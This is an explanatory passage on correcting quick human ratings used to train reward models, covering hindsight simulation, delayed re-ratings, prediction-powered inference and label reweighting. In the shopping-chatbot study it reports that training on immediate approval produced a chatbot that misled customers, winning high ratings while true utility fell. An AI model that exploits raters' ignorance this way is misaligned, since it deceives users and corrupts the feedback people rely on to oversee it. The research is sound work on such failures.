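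Giving the rater more time is the mildest correction, because the same person still decides with the same knowledge. It can't help a rater who doesn't know about the fees, whereas a mortgage adviser would immediately notice that they were left out. But the adviser doesn't know whether a particular borrower would prefer lower monthly payments or a lower total cost, so the adviser's vote on that question reflects only the adviser's own preference.

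Consequences can reveal things that neither the rater nor the expert foresaw, but they also depend on luck. If interest rates happen to move the right way, a borrower may be delighted with advice that was bad when they got it. A developer can reduce this problem by averaging over many borrowers, or over many simulated outcomes for one borrower.

Written standards take little effort to apply at scale. Lang and Forré mention feedback based on a constitution or a model spec, which are documents that describe how an AI system should behave. A rule that financial advice must state its costs would settle the mortgage pair, but it wouldn't help a rater who couldn't tell whether the stated costs were correct. In the shopping experiment described below, the rating instructions reserved the top score for accurate information, but a misleading chatbot still scored near the top because the simulated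 customer had no way to check.

The best target depends on which mistake the developer suspects. An expert or a list of typical fees is good for catching factual omissions, while hindsight works for advice whose value depends on what happens next. For tone or length, the rater's own informed choice seems hard to improve on.

### What people say after using the advice

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared people's immediate and later judgements of ordinary chatbot conversations. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate their conversations about topics such as shopping, travel and homework. When a related email, such as a booking confirmation, later appeared in Gmail, the extension showed them the old conversation and prompted them to rate it again. They rated 71 of 182 conversations both times, on average 44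 hours apart.

Most changes were for the worse. Trust changed in 40 conversations and fell in 32 of them. Relevance changed in 54 and fell in 36, and clarity fell in all 29 where it changed. The reasons varied. One participant had passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy was no longer in force. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised the scores for relevance and accuracy.

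The evidence is thin, however. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = .045), and it was one of five tests. The change in clarity had a p-value of .068, which is far too high for a 29–0 split if the test treated each conversation separately, so the tests probably compared averages for each participant. That is reasonable because one person's ratings aren't independent, but it leaves at most eight data points. About 69% of the captured conversations concerned homework, and no comparison group re-rated conversations without a triggering email. Some of the decline could come from ordinary instability in people's ratings or from the survey itself, which made one participant warier of the chatbot's affirming tone.

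Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't claim that the later rating is the correct one. They note that they can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or from hindsight bias, the tendency to think after the fact that an outcome was predictable. The study gives developers a reason to collect later judgements, but it doesn't show that these should overrule the earlier ones.

### Simulating the consequences

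Real consequences take time and can hurt the rater, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them instead, using reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the main experiment, a customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot can see each product's features. In the ordinary version, the customer rates the conversation immediately. In the hindsight version, a language model simulates the outcome of the customer's decision, such as whether the television they bought has 8K resolution, before the customer rates the service.

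The method works because a chatbot can influence a customer's expectations but not the simulated outcome. The simulator can work from the customer's purchase and the product's features without seeing the sales talk. Exaggeration therefore doesn't improve the result, even if the simulator is inaccurate, so the chatbot has no incentive to mislead the customer.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B as both customer and simulator to produce 10,000 training comparisons for each type of advice, then trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on them. They calculated a "true utility" for each purchase decision. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

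Reinforcement learning on immediate feedback brought the Llama-2 chatbot's average satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Hindsight feedback gave lower satisfaction, 0.41, but higher utility, 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model also served as the simulator, which supports the claim that the simulator needn't be very good.

Two hundred people then tried the Llama-3 chatbots across ten shopping scenarios, with half using each version. They rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could return the product, which counted as regret.

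| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who compared these chatbots using only the first rating would have seen almost no difference and slightly preferred the worse one. This is the clearest evidence here that hindsight can be a better target than quick approval. But the case was favourable because the researchers told participants what they needed, which left only a fact about the product to learn in hindsight. Mortgage advice is harder because the outcome takes years and the borrower's needs may change by then.

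The training labels also came from a language model. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. That is encouraging, but a true agreement rate of 80% would still produce ten matches out of ten about 11% of the time. Human labels would be affordable for a task this short. Participants in the main study earned $1.10 each for about five minutes, so 10,000 sessions would cost roughly $11,000 in pay.

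Liang and colleagues give an upper limit on the error from stopping the simulation too early. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, and rewards vary by at most 1 per step, then stopping after N steps changes the reward gap by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this limit is 3.1 after 10 steps, enough to reverse most comparisons, and 0.05 after 50. If each step is a month of mortgage payments, 50 steps is just over four years.

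The simulation must also show the right consequences. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the expensive one, which met the requirement, so hindsight about that purchase alone would give the customer no reason to complain. The researchers also tested a version that reveals all the information. This addresses the problem, but the simulator needs information about every option the customer didn't choose.

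### Extending careful judgements to cases nobody can check

Some answers are too hard for anyone to judge well, even with plenty of time. Contributors to AI alignment forums have suggested that a model could learn from easier cases how careful judgement corrects quick judgement, then apply the same kind of correction to the hard ones.

One proposal sorts situations by how well people understand them. Where people understand a situation fully and quickly, the learner treats their ratings as accurate. Where they understand it partly, careful deliberation sometimes shows that the first rating was wrong, and these reversals become training examples. Where they understand it least, the learner assumes some ratings are wrong in ways even deliberation wouldn't uncover, and tries to use the reversals to infer which ones. Another proposal has people judge the same answers repeatedly, with more effort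 each time, and trains a model to predict what they would conclude after unlimited reflection.

The main objection is that the result depends on the learner's prior, meaning its assumptions about which patterns are likely before it sees the data. Suppose raters choose B 75% of the time on a first pass of 20 seconds, 65% on a second pass of 200 seconds and 60% on a third pass of 2,000 seconds. B's share falls by 10 points and then by 5. If each further fall is half as large as the last, B's share settles at 55% and B remains the better answer. If the next falls are instead a third of 10 points, then a quarter, then a fifth, and so on, A overtakes B on the eighth pass. Both patterns fit the data, and testing which is right is impractical because the eighth pass would take a rater more than six years.

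The critic who raised the objection also doubted that "correct judgement" has a clear meaning in such cases, since nobody can isolate a person to think for 500 years. Another worry is that a learner will by default predict what people would approve of after careful study, so the reviewer would accept an answer that fools careful people.

The proposer of the familiarity scheme replied that we know some features of likely failures, such as seductively presented answers, and should be able to use that knowledge. A developer could, for instance, write answers designed to fool raters and train the reward model to score them low. That would help against tricks someone has thought of. It seems more promising as a way to extend careful judgements a little than as a way to reach the conclusions of ideal reflection.

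### The charge of paternalism

A rater who likes long answers could reasonably object to a reviewer that treats that preference as a mistake. The rater's choices can't prove the reviewer wrong, because they are consistent with both a real preference and a mistake.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's definition, an AI system overrides a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their own behaviour serves that reward badly. The definition has no neutral starting point, so failing to make an imperfect person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. A system that served the person's preferences as well as possible would then take control away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't yet capture self-determination. A reviewer that overturns every choice it considers mistaken also gives no weight to people's interest in deciding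 for themselves.

One reply is that leaving quick ratings alone isn't neutral either. The chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate approval steered people, often into purchases they then wanted to return. A correction is also hard to call paternalistic if it follows the person's own later judgement. But other people can influence that later judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite older psychological research in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side, and in which people's answers about their own values shifted with the order of the questions. A developer who shows raters only the evidence against B can lead them to prefer A.

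Paid raters also have little personal stake, because they won't be taking the mortgage advice. The people affected are the policy's users, and this makes the charge more serious in one respect, because training with a single reward model can impose one view of good length or tone on all of them.

The most defensible limit is probably to let the reviewer correct raters' factual mistakes but not their tastes. It could correct a rater's belief that B covers the fees, but not the rater's liking for detailed answers. Ratings can't show whether they reflect a mistake or a taste, so the developer would have to ask raters, for example by showing them a sample of overturned ratings with the reasons and recording which changes they accept. If a rater understands that B leaves out the fees and still prefers it, the reviewer should need a very good reason to overturn that choice.

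## Collecting slow judgements and learning to predict them

Whichever target a developer chooses, people have to produce examples of it, and each one may take minutes or hours. To reduce this work, the developer can collect quick judgements on every item and slow ones on a small random sample, then train a model to predict the slow judgement from the quick one. A small sample works well for correcting an average, such as the share of answers people approve of, but much less well for correcting individual labels.

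### The basic design

In the plan for the mortgage answers, raters take twenty seconds to choose between two answers, and do this for thousands of pairs. The developer draws a few hundred of those pairs at random, and the same raters judge them again with half an hour and a list of typical fees. A model learns to predict the second choice from the first choice and the text of the two answers. For the other pairs, the developer uses the model's prediction in place of a slow judgement. The raters have to be the same both times because someone else's slow judgement could differ for reasons unrelated to time.

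Ought, a research organisation that tried to predict slow judgements, says on its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, that a single slow label could take five hours of work. Evans's 2017 slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, describe two ways quick judgements can help. During training, they make up for the shortage of slow labels. Later, a person's quick guess about a new item gives the model information about a question it may be unable to answer itself. In his example, Alice gives a politician's claim a 50% chance of being true after 20 seconds, 20% after about five minutes and 0% after days of research.

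### The Fermi and Politifact experiment

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tested the plan on two kinds of question in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). Fermi questions, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, call for a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Politifact questions ask whether a statement by a US politician or journalist is true, as judged by professional fact-checkers. People answered each question with a probability. They could search the web for the Politifact questions but not for the Fermi questions.

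Each person judged each question in three stages. On Fermi they had 15 seconds for a first answer, another 60 seconds to change it, and a final 180 seconds. On Politifact the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The researchers collected 18,577 Fermi judgements from 619 people and 7,974 Politifact judgements from 594 people, most of them volunteers from social media.

Everyone had gone through all three stages, so the researchers hid most of the slow judgements to imitate a dataset where few are available. Light masking kept the slow judgement for 10% of person-question pairs, and heavy masking kept it for 3%. The algorithms then had to predict the slow judgements in a separate test set. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave.

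| Method | Fermi: none hidden | Fermi: light | Fermi: heavy | Politifact: none hidden | Politifact: light | Politifact: heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Neural network, linear over time | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
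| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| True answer, full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Typical response, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The first four methods are forms of collaborative filtering, which streaming services use to predict your rating of a film from the ratings of people like you. The regression pools everyone's judgements of a question and estimates how they change with time. It doesn't use the question's text or information about who made each judgement.

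After taking square roots, the Fermi error is about 37 percentage points for always answering 50%, 31 for the regression with every slow judgement available, and 33 for matrix factorisation, the best method under heavy masking. Hiding 97% of the slow judgements therefore removed only about a third of the improvement in squared error over always answering 50%. That is encouraging for the plan, although the improvement was small to begin with. On Politifact, even the best result, 0.123, is only 10% below the error from always answering 50%.

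The test was harder than a reviewer's job in one respect, because a reviewer working on preference pairs would always have the rater's own quick choice. For each slow judgement in the test set, the researchers removed the same person's medium judgement from the training data, and with 80% probability the quick one too. The algorithms therefore usually had to predict a person's slow judgement from what other people thought.

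### What was wrong with the dataset

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea. The first problem was that the quick and slow judgements were too similar. People didn't have to use all their time, so a "slow" judgement could take 30 seconds or less. In the pilot that Evans describes, with paid workers and longer limits, accuracy on Fermi questions rose from 59% for the quickest judgements to 79% for the slowest. On Politifact it rose only from 56% to 65%, and squared error got worse because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. A model trained to predict those slow judgements would have learned some overconfidence along with the extra accuracy.

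Differences between people were also hard to tell from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. Probabilities for true-or-false questions weren't very informative either, because many questions were so easy that nearly everyone was sure of the answer.

The third problem was that the algorithms couldn't use the questions themselves. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and the language models of 2018 overfitted when trained on so few. This is the problem today's language models are best suited to fix, because their pretraining already covers a great deal about whales and politicians, and they don't have to learn from 2,379 examples which questions people find hard.

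But the table suggests limits to what that would achieve. One row shows a hypothetical method that is given the true answer and predicts how people typically respond to questions with that answer. Its error is 0.112 on Politifact, which is lower than the best real method's, and 0.111 on Fermi, which is higher than the regression's with all the slow judgements. A model that combined the true answer with other people's quick judgements might beat both, but the researchers didn't test one.

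Another row shows that predicting everyone will give the true answer with full confidence produces errors of 0.216 and 0.242, far worse than always answering 50%. A strong language model that only works out the right answer could do just as badly, because the task is to predict what a particular person will think after a few minutes, including their mistakes and hesitation.

No model can make up for raters who didn't use the extra time, or for having only five answers per person, so these problems require new data. Evans and colleagues recommend tasks in which each bit of extra work improves the answer slightly, along with practice questions and many more judgements per person. They had begun a third task, in which researchers rated how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. Of the three tasks, it would have been the closest to rating AI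 answers, because there is no true answer to look up.

The old data is in the public repository *Predicting Slow Judgments*, so anyone can try a current model on it. The Politifact results would need careful interpretation, because the fact-checkers' verdicts have been online for years and a language model may have been trained on them. The repository also has a script that generates new Fermi questions, but someone would have to collect human judgements of them.

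### No paired dataset for AI answers

Evans and colleagues built their own dataset because existing collections of slow judgements, such as reviewers' scores for academic papers, had no matching quick judgements. Similarly, no public dataset from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain both quick and slow ratings of the same AI answers by the same people.

The shopping study by Liang and colleagues comes closest, but people gave their second ratings after receiving new information, not after thinking for longer. Their immediate ratings were significantly correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback (p = 0.0005), but not for the one trained on immediate approval (p = 0.47). With only 100 people per chatbot, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but the result suggests that training on quick approval can remove from quick ratings some of the information a predictor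 would need.

Other recent datasets have some of the right parts:

- In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged 100 items from each of two preference datasets, taking a little under a minute per item. They then spent about five minutes explaining their reasoning aloud. A fresh choice at the end of those five minutes would provide a slow judgement for almost no extra cost, and 100 items per person is a big improvement on five.
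- *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat their choices after three days. They preferred the same answer again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Nobody had asked them to think for longer, so the figures reflect only ordinary instability.
- *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how people read two answers before choosing. They re-read an answer in about half of the trials, most often the one they went on to pick, and rarely went back to the prompt. A predictor could use such records as an extra input.
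- For Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers both scored answers against a rubric and chose between them, on 30 legal tasks. Scoring may well take more thought than picking a winner, but the comparison is between two formats and not between two speeds.

A developer who wants to train a reviewer on slow judgements will probably have to collect them. At five minutes each, 200 judgements would take about 17 hours.

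### Correcting an average

Those 200 ratings are already enough for a useful correction if the developer only wants an average. Suppose quick raters approve of 70% of 10,000 answers. The developer draws another 200 answers at random from the same source, and raters judge each one both quickly and slowly. They approve of 72% when quick and 60% when slow. Quick ratings are therefore about 12 points too generous, and the corrected estimate is

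70% + (60% − 72%) = 58%

The 60% needs correcting because quick raters liked the 200 answers slightly more than the 10,000, so the sample probably contains a slightly higher share of good answers than the full set.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method, which they designed for cheap predictions from a machine-learning system. The algebra works equally well for quick human ratings. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages under the name "difference estimator". It gives the right answer on average however bad the cheap ratings are, because the paired items measure their error directly. A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

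1.96 × √(V(quick − slow)/n + V(quick)/N)

where V is a variance, n is the number of paired items (200) and N is the size of the large set (10,000). The second term is tiny here, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 pairs. It depends on how many individual ratings changed, which the averages don't reveal. A fall from 72% to 60% is a net loss of 24 approvals. Perhaps 24 raters withdrew their approval and nobody moved the other way, or perhaps 44 withdrew it and 20 others gave it.

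| Approval withdrawn | Approval newly given | Slow ratings only | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 60% ± 6.8 | 58% ± 4.6 | 58.4% ± 4.4 |
| 34 | 10 | 60% ± 6.8 | 58% ± 6.3 | 58.9% ± 5.8 |
| 44 | 20 | 60% ± 6.8 | 58% ± 7.7 | 59.4% ± 6.5 |

In the last row the full correction is less precise than throwing away the 10,000 quick ratings. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the quick ratings a weight λ (unrelated to the KL penalty with the same symbol):

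estimate = slow average + λ × (quick average of the large set − quick average of the pairs)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the slow ratings, and with λ = 1 it applies the full correction. The best λ is the covariance between quick and slow ratings divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the quick ones. In the middle row the best λ is 0.55, and the 10,000 quick ratings add about as much precision as 78 more slow ones would. This gain is modest, but the quick ratings have usually been collected already.

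Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their intervals "always improve" on those from the slow labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only for large samples, because the developer has to estimate λ from the same few slow ratings. For normally distributed data, the intervals improve only if the correlation between quick and slow ratings exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. With 200 pairs the threshold is 0.07, and the correlations in all three rows are well above it. With 20 pairs it is 0.24, and the correlation in the last row, 0.31, is only just above it. Mani and colleagues also find that reusing the same ratings makes the intervals too narrow, so the last column of the table is a little optimistic. To correct this, they choose λ on one half of the pairs, apply it to the other half, then swap the halves and average the results.

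The number of slow ratings needed also depends on the correlation. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in slow ratings that the quick ones explain. An interval of ±3 points would take about 1,025 slow ratings alone, or about 750 if combined with quick ratings at the middle row's correlation of 0.54. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same method to evaluation, where an automatic score can replace some of the human ratings.

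A trained reviewer can improve on this by giving better predictions than the raw quick ratings. But if the reviewer learned from the 200 slow ratings, its errors on those same items will look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) shows how to train the predictor on the small labelled set and still correct for its errors. It reports more precise results than setting aside some of the slow labels only for training.

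### Why the paired items must be random

The correction assumes that the paired items resemble the large set. Suppose half the answers are easy to judge, with 90% approval at either speed, and half are hard, with 50% approval in quick ratings and 26% in slow ones. Overall approval then falls from 70% to 58%. A developer who collects slow ratings only for hard answers will measure a fall of 24 points, subtract it from 70%, and estimate overall approval at 46%. Collecting more slow ratings of hard answers would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be about 12 points too low.

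A developer can send raters more of the disputed or complicated cases, which seem to need slow judgement most, by giving each item a known chance of selection and weighting the results to compensate. It is harder to correct for raters skipping the longest items, because nobody knows how likely they were to skip a given item.

A correction can also go out of date when the policy changes, so each new policy needs its own paired sample. In the shopping study, hindsight lowered the average rating by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate approval and raised it by 0.02 for the other chatbot. Applying the first correction to the second chatbot would give it an average rating of 2.60 instead of 3.71.

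### Why single labels are harder

Reward models train on labels for individual items, and an average doesn't show which of those labels are wrong. In the middle row of the table, raters withdrew 34 of 144 approvals and reversed 10 of 56 disapprovals. At those rates, about 2,190 of the 10,000 quick labels would change on slow judgement. A developer who knows only these rates should leave every label alone, since any given label is more likely to stand than to change. Overturning 1,200 approvals at random would bring the average approval rate to the correct 58%, but about 917 of those approvals were correct, so the number of wrong labels would rise to roughly 2,820.

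To do better, a reviewer has to predict which judgements would change, and it has only 44 examples of change to learn from. If it wrongly overturns one label and wrongly keeps another, the errors cancel out in an average, but the reward model still trains on both. The best Fermi predictions missed by about 31 points, so they would be an unreliable basis for overturning anyone's choice.

As a compromise, the developer could split the items into ten topics and correct each topic's approval rate separately. That would leave about 20 pairs per topic, with an uncertainty of around ±20 points. Getting back to ±6 in every topic would take about 2,000 pairs.

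Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to a model's training loss:

corrected loss = slow-label loss on the pairs + λ × (quick-label loss on the large set − quick-label loss on the pairs)

Their results cover logistic regression, which includes a Bradley-Terry model with a few features. In the earlier example, where quick raters gave the longer answer a bonus of 1.79, a developer could use slow judgements of a few hundred preference pairs to re-estimate that bonus, with a confidence interval. A sample of this size probably can't do more than that for a reward model.

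The guarantee doesn't extend to a large neural network. With λ = 1 and β = 1, each pair where the slow judgement reversed the quick one adds −d to the summed loss, where d is the score gap in favour of the slow choice. A network big enough to memorise 200 pairs could keep lowering the corrected loss by increasing d on the reversed pairs, and it might learn nothing about any other pair.

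## Correcting the labels before training

A few hundred slow judgements can correct an average, but they don't show which of the remaining labels are wrong. To correct labels one at a time, a developer needs more information about each one. This information could come from a language model's rating, the predictions of other reward models, the labels on similar answers, or a set of labels that people have checked carefully. The developer can then give a doubtful label less weight, soften it into a probability, drop it, or flip it, which overrides the rater completely.

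In the mortgage example, ten hasty raters cast four votes for A and six for B, while careful raters would have split eight to two for A. The table shows what happens when a reviewer treats all six votes for B alike.

| Treatment of the six votes for B | A's share |
|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 40% |
| Soften each to 50–50 | 70% |
| Cut each one's weight to 0.02 | 97% |
| Drop them | 100% |
| Flip them | 100% |

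The target is 80% for A, because two in ten careful raters still prefer B. A reviewer that treats every vote for B as a mistake can easily push A's share above that target. Lowering the weight of those votes can change the result almost as much as dropping them.

### Lowering a label's weight

Horter and colleagues keep every label and reduce the influence of choices that seem to reflect a cognitive bias, a predictable error of judgement such as relying too heavily on the first piece of information. A language model reads the prompt, the answers and the rater's choice, then estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects such a bias. The rationality parameter for that label is

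β = logistic(k(θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals 0.5, and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a D of 0.2 gives β = 0.95 and a D of 0.9 gives β = 0.02. In their larger experiment, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which makes β act more like an on-off switch. With these settings, β falls from 0.82 at D = 0.35 to 0.18 at D = 0.45.

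D describes the rater's choice rather than the question, so a rater who resists a tempting wrong answer gets a low D and keeps nearly full influence. Earlier work lowered β for whole situations that looked difficult, based on signals such as the time spent. Horter and colleagues tried a version of this on a small set of questions, and the trained model got 9.4% right, about the same as with no correction (9.9%). With D based on the choice, the model got 54.6% right.

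The parameter β goes inside the logistic function, so it isn't quite an ordinary weight. If d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the loss is −log logistic(βd). Its derivative with respect to d is

−β(1 − logistic(βd))

A developer could instead multiply the ordinary loss by a weight w, which gives

−w(1 − logistic(d))

When β = w, the two have the same effect at d = 0. At d = 3, with both set to 0.5, the derivative is −0.091 with β and −0.024 with w. A low β represents a rater who chooses erratically, so even at a gap of 3 the predicted probability of the rater's choice is only 82%, and training continues to widen the gap. The outside weight w leaves that probability at 95%, so little remains to learn.

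In the mortgage example, an outside weight of one sixth on each vote for B gives A exactly 80%. Using one sixth as β gives A 86%, and reaching 80% requires a β of about 0.23. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, that corresponds to a D of 0.44. If the judge outputs 0.50 instead, A gets 96%. So this kind of reviewer may rank the answers correctly without getting close to the raters' considered split.

No positive β or weight can turn a vote for B into a vote for A. If all ten raters had chosen B, A could score higher than B only through what the reward model had learned from other pairs. The method therefore relies on a minority of raters who avoided the mistake.

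### Results with simulated bias

Horter and colleagues simulated the raters in this experiment. They took multiple-choice questions designed to provoke cognitive biases and reduced each to a correct answer and a biased answer. In the main version, they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. The larger of their two collections, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 types of bias. The judge was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, and the policy was a related model that learned to answer A or B.

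| Biased labels per correct label | Policy correct, β fixed at 1 | Policy correct, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same model without this training got 42.4%. At three to one, other fixed values of β and random ones did about as badly as β = 1, since none of them systematically favours the correct minority. A dynamic β clearly prevents this collapse. But guessing between the two options would get about 50%, so 67.6% is less impressive than the comparison with 1.8% suggests.

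The formula predicts the decline down the last column. Considered on its own, a question with three biased labels and one correct label is resolved correctly only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. With five biased labels, it must be more than five times as large.

The chosen settings also let the judge overrule a large majority of raters when it scores two answers almost equally. Suppose it gives the correct answer a D of 0.48 and the biased one 0.52. With k = 30 and θ = 0.4, the two values of β are 0.083 and 0.027, a ratio of just over three, which is enough to overrule a three-to-one majority. On validation questions, the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time, so a developer could have had about 82% correct labels by ignoring the simulated raters and accepting whichever answer the judge rated less biased. Real raters should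 contribute more, because they know things about their own preferences that a judge doesn't, but this experiment couldn't test that.

The results also varied sharply between types of bias, which the average doesn't show. For 21 types, the judge was more than 85% accurate, and the policy improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four types, the judge was less than 55% accurate, and the policy improved by at most one point. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that a poor judge did no further damage, but the baseline was near 2%, so performance could hardly have fallen further. On those four types, the policy was probably much worse than before training.

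They also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The adjustments to β still helped more on the pairs the judge got right than they hurt on the others, though the ratio of benefit to harm fell from 1.84 to 1.12. This calculation used only the β values, without training new models.

The method also needs some labels known to be correct. Horter and colleagues tuned k and θ on validation questions with known answers. They then used 20 examples of each of the 29 bias types, 580 in total, to find where the judge's scores were consistently backwards so that they could reverse them. A developer with real raters would need a similar set of checked labels.

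The judge's information doesn't come from the raters, so it can recognise a mistake that three quarters of them make. But it has to be checking for that kind of mistake already. A judge that checks for anchoring won't help if raters are overlooking fees, and one that shares the raters' preference for long answers may not flag that preference as a mistake.

### Softening a label

With label smoothing, if P is the reward model's predicted probability that the chosen answer wins, the loss becomes

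−(1 − α) log P − α log(1 − P)

where α is the amount of smoothing. The loss is lowest at P = 1 − α, so with α = 0.1 the ideal gap between the scores is ln 9, or 2.2. If the gap grows beyond that, training pulls the scores back together, which a lower weight never does.

Smoothing can help even with labels that are probably right. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the 10% of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless pairs with the strongest preferences. Its training loss quickly fell to zero as it learned surface patterns, while its validation loss rose. Softer labels improved its performance considerably. Smoothing reduces overconfidence, but applying the same α to every pair can't correct a preference for long answers.

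Using a separate α for each label can change which answer has the majority. Suppose A has four votes and B has six, and the reviewer correctly estimates that a careful second look would reverse four of the six votes for B. It gives each of those six votes α = 0.67 and leaves A's votes unchanged, so A's share rises from 40% to (4 + 6 × 0.67)/10, or 80%. This is a partial flip, because an α above one half makes each vote for B count more toward A than toward B.

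Paired quick and slow ratings provide a direct check on these estimates. About two thirds of the labels to which the reviewer assigns an α near 0.67 should change when the rater gets more time. If only a third do, the reviewer is overruling people too often, even if it ranks doubtful labels well.

### Estimating how often raters slip

Another approach starts from two error rates. Let μ be the chance that a rater who would choose A on reflection picks B in haste, and ν the chance of the opposite mistake. Then

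quick share for A = (1 − μ − ν) × considered share for A + ν

With random flips of 20%, μ and ν are both 0.2, and a considered share of 80% becomes 68%. The hasty mortgage ratings fit μ = 0.5 and ν = 0, because half of the eight raters who should choose A pick B and nobody errs the other way. A developer who knows the rates can solve the same equation for the considered share whether the errors are random or systematic.

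The same rates give a corrected loss. Write L_A for the ordinary loss if the label says A, and L_B for the loss if it says B. A vote for A then contributes

[(1 − ν)L_A − μL_B] / (1 − μ − ν)

and a vote for B contributes the same expression with A and B, and μ and ν, swapped. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 0, each vote for A becomes 2L_A − L_B, and each vote for B stays L_B. The four votes for A and six for B add up to 8L_A + 2L_B, exactly the loss from eight careful votes for A and two for B.

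Many earlier methods assume that the same rates apply everywhere. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate them separately for each item, because some comparisons are much easier to get wrong. If a user asks for a meeting at 10 AM and one answer moves it to 2 PM, hardly anyone will misjudge it. Raters disagree more when one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. (CleanRM treats one of those preferences as true and the other as noise, which is a normative assumption and not something the error rates can justify.)

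Quick labels alone can't identify the rates, just as they can't reveal a shared bias, so CleanRM needs a small set of clean labels, for instance from an expert audit. The published method works with ratings of single answers, such as likes, which come up more often in real products than comparisons. It has three steps:

1. A neural network guesses μ and ν for each item, and the guesses convert the noisy label into an estimate of the true one. With μ = 0.5 and ν = 0, a positive rating becomes 2 and a negative one stays 0. Single estimates can look odd, but if 40% of ratings are positive, they average 0.8.
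2. Training adjusts the network until the estimates resemble the clean labels on similar texts. It measures the mismatch with optimal transport, the lowest total cost of turning one collection of points into another. Here the cost combines the difference between two labels with the distance between the texts they describe.
3. The reward model trains with the corrected loss, using the estimated rates.

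Pan and colleagues prove that the loss is right on average if the rates are right and μ + ν is less than 1. They also report better results than earlier denoising methods. Because the clean labels come from experts rather than from the quick ratings, this approach can in principle find an error that most raters share, unless the experts also skim the answers.

Small errors in the rates can greatly change the corrected labels. Suppose a developer has 200 careful re-ratings of answers like those in the mortgage pair, and 160 of them favour A. If 80 of those 160 were originally votes for B, the estimate of μ is 0.5, give or take 0.08. Even if the 40% quick share and ν = 0 are exactly right, the corrected share for A could be from 69% to 95%. Estimating a separate rate for every item from the same few labels is even harder, and depends on similar texts having similar error rates.

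Like the corrected loss for paired ratings, the subtraction lets a large network memorise single labels, because 2L_A − L_B keeps falling as the gap widens. The proof covers only the average loss for fixed scores.

### Dropping labels that don't fit

Developers can leave out labels that seem unreliable. Many filters drop pairs on which the reward model's loss is high, because a high loss means the label contradicts the model's current scores. But filtering by the model's own scores tends to keep the labels that match its mistakes.

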